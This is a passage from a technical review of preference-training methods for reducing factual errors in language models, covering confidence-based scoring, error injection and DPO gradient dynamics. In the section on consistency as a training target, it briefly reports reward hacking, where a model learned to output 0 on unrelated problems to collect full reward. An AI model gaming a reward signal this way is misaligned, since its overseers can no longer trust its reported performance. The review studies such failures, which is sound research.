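| FactTune-MC, rerun | 30.9% (11.0 / 21.3) | 42.7% (12.6 / 16.2) |
| P(True), unmodified judge | 31.3% (6.2 / 13.2) | 42.7% (8.5 / 11.2) |
| P(True), trained judge | 38.3% (8.5 / 13.5) | 46.5% (12.1 / 14.4) |

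FactTune-MC gained only 0.2 and 2.2 points here, compared with 21.5 and 14.5 in the preprint. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because they used far fewer training prompts, so the table is weak evidence of how the methods compare with more data. They did not test fact-checked pairs.

APEFT, introduced by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, also asks the model true-or-false questions, but combines this with external fact-checking. Its main training data are about 2,700 pairs of biographies that FActScore ranked against evidence. Yuan and colleagues added 2,063 pairs about single facts. They asked the model many times whether each fact was true and kept the facts it judged correctly only some of the time. The correct verdict became the chosen response and the wrong one the rejected response. The model's inconsistency therefore determines which of these facts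 to train on, but choosing the better verdict still requires knowing the truth.

The added pairs had mixed effects on long answers. With DPO, they raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's precision from 87.4% to 88.1% on biographies and from 62.4% to 63.7% on open-ended questions about other topics. They lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's precision from 91.9% to 90.7% on biographies and from 72.3% to 69.5% on the open-ended questions. But that model improved on short questions, with accuracy on one test rising from 70.2% to 77.3%.

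### Counting sentences that recur

Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO) scores responses without using GPT-3.5 or questions. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each prompt and treated every sentence as one fact. A small embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, grouped sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence added one point to its response's score if its group had at least two members and subtracted one point otherwise. The responses with the highest and lowest scores formed the DPO pair. Building a pair took 3.3 seconds, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracted and verified the facts.

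Requiring only two similar sentences in 30 responses is a lenient test of consistency, and a response's total score also depends on its length. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen responses were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, wrote three one-off sentences for every recurring one, so long responses lost points and the chosen responses were shorter.

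Chen and colleagues compared ACPO with FactAlign, which learns from fact-checked labels. Both methods were trained on the training prompts from LongFact, a set of questions on many topics. The number of claims per answer is in brackets.

| Model and test | No tuning | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% (121) | 83.3% (120) | 82.1% (144) |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% (61) | 57.1% (57) | 58.0% (68) |
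| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% (90) | 81.2% (114) | 84.6% (71) |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% (88) | 47.1% (101) | 51.8% (67) |

ACPO's average lead of 1.95 points comes mostly from Phi-3-mini, where its answers contained far fewer claims. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives about 60 supported claims per LongFact answer for ACPO, 92 for FactAlign and 70 for the untuned model. The Llama-3 results are stronger evidence for self-scoring, because ACPO's LongFact answers contained about 118 supported claims, compared with 100 for FactAlign, with precision only 1.2 points lower.

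FactAlign uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization instead of DPO, so this comparison does not isolate the difference between confidence and evidence. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization learns from individual responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compares confidence with fact-checking, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Intuitor, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for being confident in its own output, raised precision on biographies from 48.7% to 52.7%. DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore did about as well, reaching 53.0%. But when both methods used reinforcement learning, FActScore was the better reward, raising precision to 57.6%.

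Training on P(True) had a larger drawback. Starting from the pre-trained model, it raised precision on biographies from 46.8% to 52.0%, but recall on LongFact fell from 0.61 to 0.23. With $K=64$, that is a drop from about 39 supported claims per answer to about 15. Reinforcement learning with FActScore reached 54.8% precision and left recall almost unchanged, at 0.63.

### Errors that the model repeats

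All these methods assume that a claim the model repeats or endorses is more likely to be true. Suppose the model answers "York" 19 times out of 20 when asked where Marsh was born. The claim that she was born in York then scores 0.95, although it is false. Sampling 2,000 answers would not help, because it would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

A few such errors can reverse a pair. Take two biographies with ten claims each, eight of which are true, appear in both and score 0.80 on average. The first biography also has two errors that the model repeats 95% of the time. The second has two true claims instead, on which only half of the model's answers agree. FactTune-MC gives them

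$$\frac{8(0.80)+2(0.95)}{10}=0.83\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8(0.80)+2(0.50)}{10}=0.74.$$

Their factual precision is 0.80 and 1.00. FactTune-MC would choose the biography with the two errors and reject the one with none.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in short answers to trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and all 15 further samples meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

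They also tested how well different signals separate errors from correct answers. The entropy of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing. This is almost true by definition, since an error that never varies has the same low entropy as a well-known fact. P(True) remained somewhat useful on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, which is a reason to ask the model about the claim itself.

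A second model can also help detect self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues found that adding signals from a second model improved detection, even when that model had only 3 billion parameters.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then reworded the prompts, for example in the voice of a child with a school project. The model now got some of the answers wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers. In one setting, about a fifth of the pre-trained Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and a fifth of the errors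 from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9. These are not rates for ordinary biographies, because the researchers designed the prompts to cause errors and excluded questions to which the model did not know the answer.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports how well a model's confidence, before any training, separated true claims from false ones in long answers. The AUROC was 0.69 on biographies, 0.59 on LongFact and 0.54 on FactBench, another set of fact-seeking prompts. Confidence is thus a usable guide for biographies, the task on which FactTune-MC did best, but barely better than guessing on FactBench.

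### When agreement becomes the target

FactTune-MC computes its scores before DPO begins, so the model cannot raise them by changing its answers. It can when a method keeps rescoring it during training. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, repeatedly trained models to prefer their most consistent answers to reasoning problems and reported large gains. Later experiments with majority voting, which rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, show how training for consistency can fail. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement among a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to competition mathematics problems rose quickly, but accuracy did not. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a smaller Qwen model had learned to give 0 as its final answer to unrelated science problems. It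 earned the full reward for this, although its written reasoning had reached the correct results.

ACPO's second round of training shows a milder form of this in long answers. Phi-3-mini's average consistency score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, while its precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the training questions.

Recent methods still use the model's confidence but correct it with evidence. Li and colleagues warn that judging truth by a model's own knowledge can reinforce its mistakes, so their method checks the model's claims against Wikipedia before training. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore's web searches to determine which reasoning steps the model learns to mark as reliable.

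Liu and Wang have the model write each claim with a confidence between 0 and 1. VeriScore checks the claims, and a larger Llama model rewrites the confidence values and the reasoning behind them to match the verdicts. DPO then trains on pairs of responses that make the same claims, where the chosen response is the one with the corrected confidence. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims only after this stage, because training for both goals at once led the model to express high confidence in everything. The full procedure raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, and most of that gain came with the DPO stage.

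## How are pairs built by writing false details into good responses?

In error injection, a language model writes false details into an answer that someone already trusts, so the original ranks above the falsified version from the start. Fact-checking and confidence scoring, by contrast, are ways to determine which of several answers is more accurate.

### KnowTuning: a list of false facts

Lyu and colleagues started with 4,000 general questions and 4,000 medical ones, each with a reference answer. GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, and the recipe has four steps:

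1. **Extract.** GPT-3.5 breaks the reference answer into atomic claims, using a prompt taken from FActScore. In a manual check of 50 answers, only three needed claims to be split or merged.
2. **Revise.** GPT-3.5 turns every claim into a false one. In the examples in its prompt, "Sandworms are huge" becomes "Sandworms are tiny", and apple trees that grow worldwide become trees found only in Antarctica.
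3. **Join.** The false claims, placed one after another, form the rejected response.
4. **Rephrase.** GPT-3.5 writes a new answer from the true claims, and this becomes the chosen response. The new wording is meant to keep the model from overfitting to the original answers.

For the invented botanist Elena Marsh, this might give the following pair:

- Chosen: "Elena Marsh, a botanist born in Leeds in 1902, studied at Manchester and published a moss atlas in 1938."
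- Rejected: "Elena Marsh was a sculptor. Elena Marsh was born in Cardiff. Elena Marsh was born in 1887. Elena Marsh studied at Durham. Elena Marsh published a fern atlas. The atlas appeared in 1956."

Two more pairs per question use the same chosen response. In one, the rejected response is made by deleting a random half of the true claims and joining the rest, to teach completeness. In the other, the rejected response joins all the true claims in random order, to teach logical structure. Each set of 4,000 questions therefore yields 12,000 pairs, and in 8,000 of them the rejected response contains no deliberate falsehood.

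### F-DPO: labels, flipping and a margin

F-DPO, the method of Chaduvula and colleagues, mixes injected errors with ordinary preference data. It starts with Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 pairs ranked by people and by models. The higher-ranked response in a pair can be the one with the error. For example, an annotator may prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the bare answer "Canberra".

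GPT-4o-mini, prompted to be extremely strict, labels each response $h=0$ if it is factual and $h=1$ if it is "hallucinated". Vague, incomplete or unverifiable responses also get $h=1$, so the label does not distinguish a true but vague answer from a false one.

Chaduvula and colleagues then prompted a language model to rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors while keeping the text fluent, confident and plausible. They added these synthetic variants to the Skywork pairs and sampled from the merged set to balance the combinations of labels.

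The last step is label flipping. Let $h_w$ be the label of the chosen response and $h_l$ that of the rejected one, and define

$$\Delta h=h_l-h_w.$$

If $\Delta h=-1$, the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so the two swap places. The final 45,000 pairs are of three kinds:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | $\Delta h$ | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Hallucinated | 1 | 20,000 |
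| Factual | Factual | 0 | 15,000 |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 0 | 10,000 |

F-DPO also changes the loss. Write $m=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$ for the gap between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss. F-DPO subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from this gap when only the rejected response is hallucinated:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big].$$

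For the other 25,000 pairs, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The main experiments use $\lambda=100$.

### What a penalty of 100 does

Differentiating the loss shows how hard training pushes on each pair. For one pair,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,w\,\nabla_\theta m,\qquad w=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\lambda\,\Delta h-m)\big).$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Chaduvula and colleagues do not report $\beta$, so the following table assumes 0.1, which the guide *dpo trainer* lists as the default in TRL, the library they trained with.

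| Gap $m$ | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with $\lambda=100$ and $\Delta h=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.000006 | 0.12 |

The penalty only doubles a pair's initial weight, and no value of $\beta$ could make it do more, because the weight starts at 0.5 without the penalty and cannot exceed 1. Its main effect comes later. When the gap reaches 50, ordinary DPO has almost stopped training on the pair, while F-DPO still gives it nearly full weight. F-DPO's weight does not fall to one half until the gap reaches 100, whatever the value of $\beta$. By then, the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

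This changes which pairs dominate training. At the start, the 20,000 pairs with $\Delta h=1$ make up 44% of the data but carry 62% of the total weight. If the gap grew to 20 on every pair, they would carry 87% of the weight.

DPO typically widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses by making the rejected ones less probable, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. A penalty of 100 therefore mostly pushes the model to lower the probability of the hallucinated text much further.

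When the labels are not flipped, a pair in the wrong order has $\Delta h=-1$, so its initial weight is $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005. The margin alone therefore nearly removes such pairs from training. This may explain why F-DPO worked fairly well without flipping. Chaduvula and colleagues take that result as evidence that the method is robust to noisy preferences.

### F-DPO's results

GPT-4o-mini scored the factuality of the trained models' answers to prompts held out from the same data, on a scale from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. The error rate used for biographies counts false claims instead of low-scoring answers.

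| Model | Before training: score / rate | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.80 / 7.2% | 7.90 / 8.0% | 8.84 / 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.26 / 42.4% | 6.14 / 30.2% | 7.90 / 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.95 / 18.2% | 6.50 / 23.8% | 7.60 / 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.40 / 25.8% | 6.00 / 29.0% | 7.00 / 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.01 / 43.2% | 5.02 / 40.0% | 5.80 / 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.00 / 7.2% | 8.04 / 9.2% | 8.26 / 6.8% |
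| Gemma-2-2B | 7.50 / 9.8% | 7.10 / 14.2% | 7.30 / 11.6% |

F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models and improved on the base model in six. The seventh, Gemma-2-2B, got worse, although the abstract describes the gains over the base models as consistent. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may have taught the models to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample of answers, but they can also reflect whether a response is harmful. In one published example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to a model that agreed to write a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, on the grounds that the response promoted illegal and unethical actions. It gave the F-DPO model, which largely refused, a 9. Part of the measured gain may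 therefore come from the models refusing harmful requests more often.

The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, again with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The largest drop in hallucination rate was from 11% to 9%, for Llama-3.2-1B. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.9% to 0.8%, and the rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved fivefold on the held-out prompts, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most models had little room to improve on these prompts, but the results also show that the large gains do not carry over to every kind of question.

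TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, gives evidence that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-14B picked the one correct option for 58.5% of questions after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before training and 47.2% after standard DPO. Its written answers, however, resembled the reference answers slightly less than before, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to more cautious and concise writing. The multiple-choice result suggests the model became better at recognising true statements, but does not show that its long answers contain fewer errors.

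### Did the baseline see the synthetic errors?

How to interpret the comparison with standard DPO depends on whether the baseline was trained on the synthetic variants, and the sources conflict on this. A table caption in the paper lists standard DPO with the "full 45k data", which would include the variants. According to the code repository, Vector Institute's *Factual Preference Alignment*, the baseline is standard DPO trained on Skywork preferences, which suggests that the variants were excluded.

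If the caption is right, ordinary DPO raised most models' hallucination rates even with injected errors in the data, and F-DPO's advantage came from flipping and the margin. If the repository is right, the synthetic variants may account for some of that advantage. The paper's experiments vary flipping, the penalty, the amount of data and the share of pairs with two hallucinated responses, but none removes only the synthetic variants, so the results do not show how much the injected errors helped.

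The results do show that flipping and the margin each had some effect. On Qwen2.5-14B, standard DPO had a hallucination rate of 8.0%. Adding flipping alone lowered it to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and both to 0.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, standard DPO with flipping had a slightly lower rate than full F-DPO, at 6.4% against 6.8%. The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three measures, so at least one other figure may be a copying error.

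Dropping the 10,000 pairs in which both responses were hallucinated raised the rate from 0.8% to 2.4% on Qwen2.5-14B but lowered it from 8.2% to 6.2% on Qwen2-7B.

### How much to falsify, and how

*TrueBrief* takes a more controlled approach to injecting errors, in this case into summaries. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, wanted small models to write summaries that contain only what the source text supports. Their generator starts from a good summary and works in two stages:

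- **Swapping.** Software finds the named entities, such as people, places and dates. A language model supplies "a close but different value" for some of them, and the sentence structure stays the same.
- **Paraphrasing.** Llama-3.1-8B rewords at least one sentence and sometimes all of them. Its prompt invites it to enrich the sentence with relevant details, which adds information that the source does not contain.

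The three methods make different choices:

| Choice | KnowTuning | F-DPO | TrueBrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount falsified | Every claim | Two or three facts | Some names and dates, plus added details |
| Plausibility | Sometimes absurd | Subtle | Close to the true value |
| Writer of the errors | GPT-3.5 | A language model | A language model, with Llama-3.1-8B for paraphrases |
| Rest of the text | Split into a list of claims | Open to rewriting by the same model | Partly unchanged, partly paraphrased |

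If only one fact is falsified, the two responses in a pair differ mainly in that fact, but if every claim is falsified, the model can rank the pair correctly by recognising only the most obvious falsehood. Lakara and colleagues tested different amounts of corruption on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, measuring the share of statements in its summaries that the source supports.

| Errors in the rejected summary | Faithfulness |
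|---|---|
| None injected | 0.73 |
| Swapped entities | 0.71 |
| Swapped entities and light paraphrasing | 0.77 |
| Swapped entities and heavy paraphrasing | 0.71 |
| Swapped entities and both levels of paraphrasing | 0.74 |

Light paraphrasing did best, but the evidence is weak because its score of 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04. Giving each good summary three rejected versions, with different amounts of paraphrasing, did not help. Larger models gained less from using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 0.86 and supervised fine-tuning scored 0.84, but the two tied at 3 and 7 billion.

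A model can easily reject an absurd error, such as the claim that Marsh studied on the Moon, even if it has never heard of her. To reject a subtle error, such as a change of her birthplace from Leeds to Bradford, it has to know something about her. But a detail close to the truth may not be false. If a summary calls someone British and the generator changes this to "English", both may be correct.

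The model that writes the errors leaves its own wording habits in the rejected responses. If a person or another model wrote the chosen responses, the two responses in each pair differ in authorship as well as accuracy.

Swapping single words keeps the text nearly constant but can make it incoherent. TrueBrief's prompt lists the entities without the sentences they came from, so "born in Leeds, Yorkshire" might become "born in Bristol, Lancashire". Rewriting the whole answer can fix such mismatches, but it also changes wording unrelated to the error.

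### What injection makes easier

If the generator records its edits, the builder knows exactly where the errors are in the falsified response. A list of swapped words would supply the phrase-level labels that Mask-DPO lacked, without extra annotation.

Doing without a fact-checker also saves some money, though not much in KnowTuning's case. Lyu and colleagues put KnowTuning's cost for their general questions at \$8.45, compared with \$10.53 for their version of FactTune.

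The accuracy of these labels depends on the starting text and the rewriting. KnowTuning treats the reference answers as true. F-DPO relies on GPT-4o-mini to identify the correct answers that it then corrupts, and its pipeline does not check afterwards that the new version is false. TrueBrief's paraphrases may add details that are true but missing from the source. Such details count as errors in a summary, but labelling them false in a biography would be wrong.

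Injection can also match the two responses closely in length and content, which focuses training on the error. Suppose that the responses are identical up to word $k$. Every earlier word has the same context in both, so its log-ratio cancels from the gap:

$$m=\sum_{t\ge k}\rho(y_{w,t})-\sum_{t\ge k}\rho(y_{l,t}).$$

Here $y_{w,t}$ and $y_{l,t}$ are the $t$-th words of the two responses, and $\rho$ is the log-ratio of one word given the words before it. If one biography begins "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Leeds" and the other "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Cardiff", the terms for the first seven words cancel. The terms for the words after the city cancel only approximately, because the preceding text differs.

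KnowTuning loses most of this benefit. In the example pair about Marsh, only her name cancels out between the two responses. The chosen response is one 19-word sentence, while the rejected one has six sentences totaling 33 words.

### Telling the responses apart without knowing the facts

If falsifying a response leaves traces in the text, a model can lower its DPO loss by learning those traces instead of the facts.

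In KnowTuning's joined lists, for example, the chosen answer is connected prose, and the rejected one is a string of short statements that may repeat the subject's name in every sentence. The deletion and shuffling pairs have the same contrast. A model that learned only to prefer connected prose to lists of claims could rank nearly all 12,000 pairs correctly without using any facts about the subjects. The shuffling pairs teach this preference most directly, because both answers contain the same claims, all of which are meant to be true.

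Lyu and colleagues also trained the model without each set of pairs and had GPT-4 compare the results with the full version on 200 questions. Each cell shows how often the reduced model won and lost:

| Pairs removed | Completeness | Factuality | Logical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 18.5% / 50.5% | 11.0% / 16.5% | 10.5% / 28.0% |
| False claims | 23.0% / 48.5% | 8.5% / 21.0% | 12.0% / 27.5% |
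| Shuffling | 25.5% / 47.0% | 12.0% / 15.0% | 9.5% / 30.5% |

Removing the pairs with false claims harmed factuality the most, so the model seems to learn something about accuracy from them. But it also harmed completeness nearly as much as removing the deletion pairs did, as one would expect if the model also learns a preference for fuller, connected answers from all three sets. Training on fewer pairs could have a similar effect, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. The finished model had slightly higher factual precision than the version of FactTune that Lyu and colleagues trained, but that result does not distinguish between the two explanations either.

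Such traces can also reduce how much the model learns about the facts. Suppose the difference in form alone widens the gap $m$ to 30. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight on the pair falls from 0.50 to 0.05, leaving a tenth of the original training signal for learning that Marsh was born in Leeds. F-DPO's penalty would keep the weight near 1, but training would then also keep reinforcing the difference in form.

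Subtler methods can also leave traces. F-DPO prompts a model to write false versions that sound confident. If the original answers hedge more often, the model being trained can learn that hedging marks the better response. This would fit the more cautious writing that Chaduvula and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA, although training on accuracy could also make a model more cautious. Lakara and colleagues warn that uncontrolled injection can lead a model to learn the style of the chosen response instead of faithfulness, so they try to keep the style constant.

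A builder can reduce these traces by treating both responses the same way. In KnowTuning, the prompt that turns the true claims into prose could also be used on the false ones. To check for remaining traces, the builder could hide the names, dates and numbers in both responses and train a classifier to guess which one was chosen. If the classifier did much better than chance on pairs about new subjects, the wording would still distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

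## Why would it matter whether the model made the error itself?

The DPO loss can fall by the same amount whether training penalises an error the model often makes or one it never makes. But the penalty takes a noticeable amount of probability away from the error only in the first case. The reason lies in the gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters.

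### The gradient of the DPO loss

Without F-DPO's penalty, the gradient given in the previous section is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m$, where $m=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$ is again the gap between the two log-ratios. It follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's two log-probabilities contribute to $\nabla_\theta m$:

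$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ multiplies both terms. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the gap widens. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weight, the model degenerated, and one of its summaries of a forum post repeated the word "when" over and over.

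Both terms contain logarithms, so they describe relative changes. Lowering a log-probability by 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. This frees 0.19 of probability for other answers if the error had a probability of 0.30, but only 0.00006 if it had a probability of 0.0001.

### Rejecting York or rejecting Cardiff

Suppose the model has written "Elena Marsh was born in" and is about to name a city. It assigns a probability of 0.55 to the true answer, Leeds, and 0.30 to its usual error, York. Other cities share the remaining 0.15, with almost none going to Cardiff, the injected error.

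The model first computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each word $i$. It then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels from the difference between two log-probabilities, leaving $z_w-z_l$. If the logits could move independently, a DPO step would raise the chosen word's logit, lower the rejected word's by the same amount, and leave the others alone. Here is the result of moving each by 1, with $\beta=0.1$:

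| | Before | York rejected | Cardiff rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (true) | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| York (usual error) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other cities | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gap $m$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

The probabilities of Leeds come from

$$\frac{0.55e}{0.55e+0.30/e+0.15}\approx0.85\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.55e}{0.55e+0.30+0.15}\approx0.77.$$

Raising Leeds alone would also have given 0.77, so pushing Cardiff down had almost no effect. The injected pair was still useful because York's probability fell by about half when Leeds's rose, but that benefit came entirely from the chosen answer.

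The choice of rejected answer matters more when the model is usually wrong. If Leeds starts at 0.05 and York at 0.80, the same step takes Leeds to 0.23 with York rejected but only to 0.13 with Cardiff rejected. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, which compared training methods on toy problems and instruction-following data. Lowering the probability of bad responses and drawing new samples during training both helped most when good responses were improbable under the reference model. When good responses were already probable, supervised training on a fixed dataset could work well without either.

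The loss also gives no sign that the model already ranked Leeds far above Cardiff. It measures change from the reference model, so it starts at 0.693 in any case. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how low the loss must go before the trained model ranks a pair correctly. If $c=\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)$, the ranking is correct exactly when

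$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

If the rejected answer is Cardiff, with probability 0.0001, and the chosen answer is Leeds, with probability 0.55, the loss threshold is 1.21, and the pair meets it before training. If the rejected answer is York at 0.80 and Leeds is at 0.05, the loss has to fall to 0.56. In a long response, $c$ can be much larger. If the rejected text's log-probability is 50 higher than the chosen text's, the loss has to fall to 0.007.

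They also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences about dialogue. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Many injected-error pairs would already be ranked correctly, so a falling loss on them is weak evidence that the model has become more accurate.

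### What the example leaves out

In the example, each logit moves independently, which guarantees that Leeds gains. In a real model, the logits depend on shared parameters. Each word's logit is the dot product $z_i=W_i\cdot h$, where $W_i$ is a vector for the word and $h$ is a hidden vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, which changes every word's logit by an amount proportional to $W_i\cdot(W_w-W_l)$.

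Suppose Hull held the remaining 0.15, and such a step raises Leeds's logit by 1, leaves York's unchanged and raises Hull's by 3. The gap $m$ grows by 1, so the loss falls. But Leeds's probability drops from 0.55 to 0.31, while Hull's rises to 0.63.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, in experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more probable. Their theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two answers similarly. Rejecting the model's own error could therefore cause more displacement, if the model represents York and Leeds more similarly than Cardiff and Leeds.

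For longer responses, they proposed a similarity score based on the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$ of the hidden vectors at each word of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, did not predict this loss, so a pair that differs by only one word is not necessarily risky. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one, as in KnowTuning's example about Marsh.

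Using the model's own text for both responses does not prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. Neither training on human-labelled answers from various other models nor training on the 5% of sampled pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores had this effect. Two sampled biographies with nearly the same errors might cause a similar problem, though the experiment did not test factual accuracy.

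In long sequences, the two responses give the model different contexts after the first word that differs, so training no longer raises and lowers probabilities within the same set.

**Generalization.** Training is meant to reduce errors about people who do not appear in the pairs. A pair that rejects Cardiff as a birthplace could help if the model learned something general from it, such as to name a birthplace only when it has good grounds. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) reports experiments in which the effects of DPO spread to similar text. Rewordings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rewordings of the chosen ones, although training used neither. But these were rewordings of the same answers, so the result does not show that rejecting one false birthplace makes other false birthplaces less likely.

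*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separately measured the two halves of DPO, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. On data like the training data, raising the preferred response accounted for most of the effect, and lowering the rejected one had no clear effect on the final model. On other kinds of data, lowering the rejected response also affected the result, but only later in training. Lowering it may therefore matter most for generalization, which the birthplace example cannot show.

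### The squeezing effect

When two responses differ in wording, the rejected one contains contexts that never occur in the chosen one. In such a context, DPO pushes the rejected word down without pushing any particular word up. With independent logits, a downward step of size $s$ on word $l$ changes them by

$$\Delta z_l=-s\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=s\,p_i\quad\text{for every other word } i.$$

Training pushes the rejected word's logit down hardest when the word's probability is already close to zero. It also raises the logits of the other words, with larger increases for words that are already more probable.

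Now suppose that the model's most probable answer is wrong. York has a probability of 0.55, Leeds 0.30 and Hull 0.15, and Cardiff has almost none. Pushing Cardiff down with $s=1$ raises York to 0.62 and lowers Leeds to 0.26. Pushing York down instead lowers it to 0.38 and raises Leeds to 0.44. Rejecting an improbable error can therefore make the model's most probable error more likely.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simple classifier with a softmax output, pushing down a rejected option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other option. When one option already has most of the probability, nearly all the rest lose some. The effect tends to be stronger when the rejected option is less probable.

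In a toy example with 50 options, pushing down option 11, the most probable one, moved its probability to options 6, 9 and 10, which were also fairly probable. Pushing down option 42 instead, which had a probability of about 0.00001, made option 11 much more probable and lowered the probability of even options 6, 9 and 10.

They then trained six language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the rewordings all eventually lost probability. To find out where it had gone, they tracked the model's most likely word at each position. In one run, the total log-probability of these words rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This concentrates probability on the model's most likely continuations, whether they are right or wrong.

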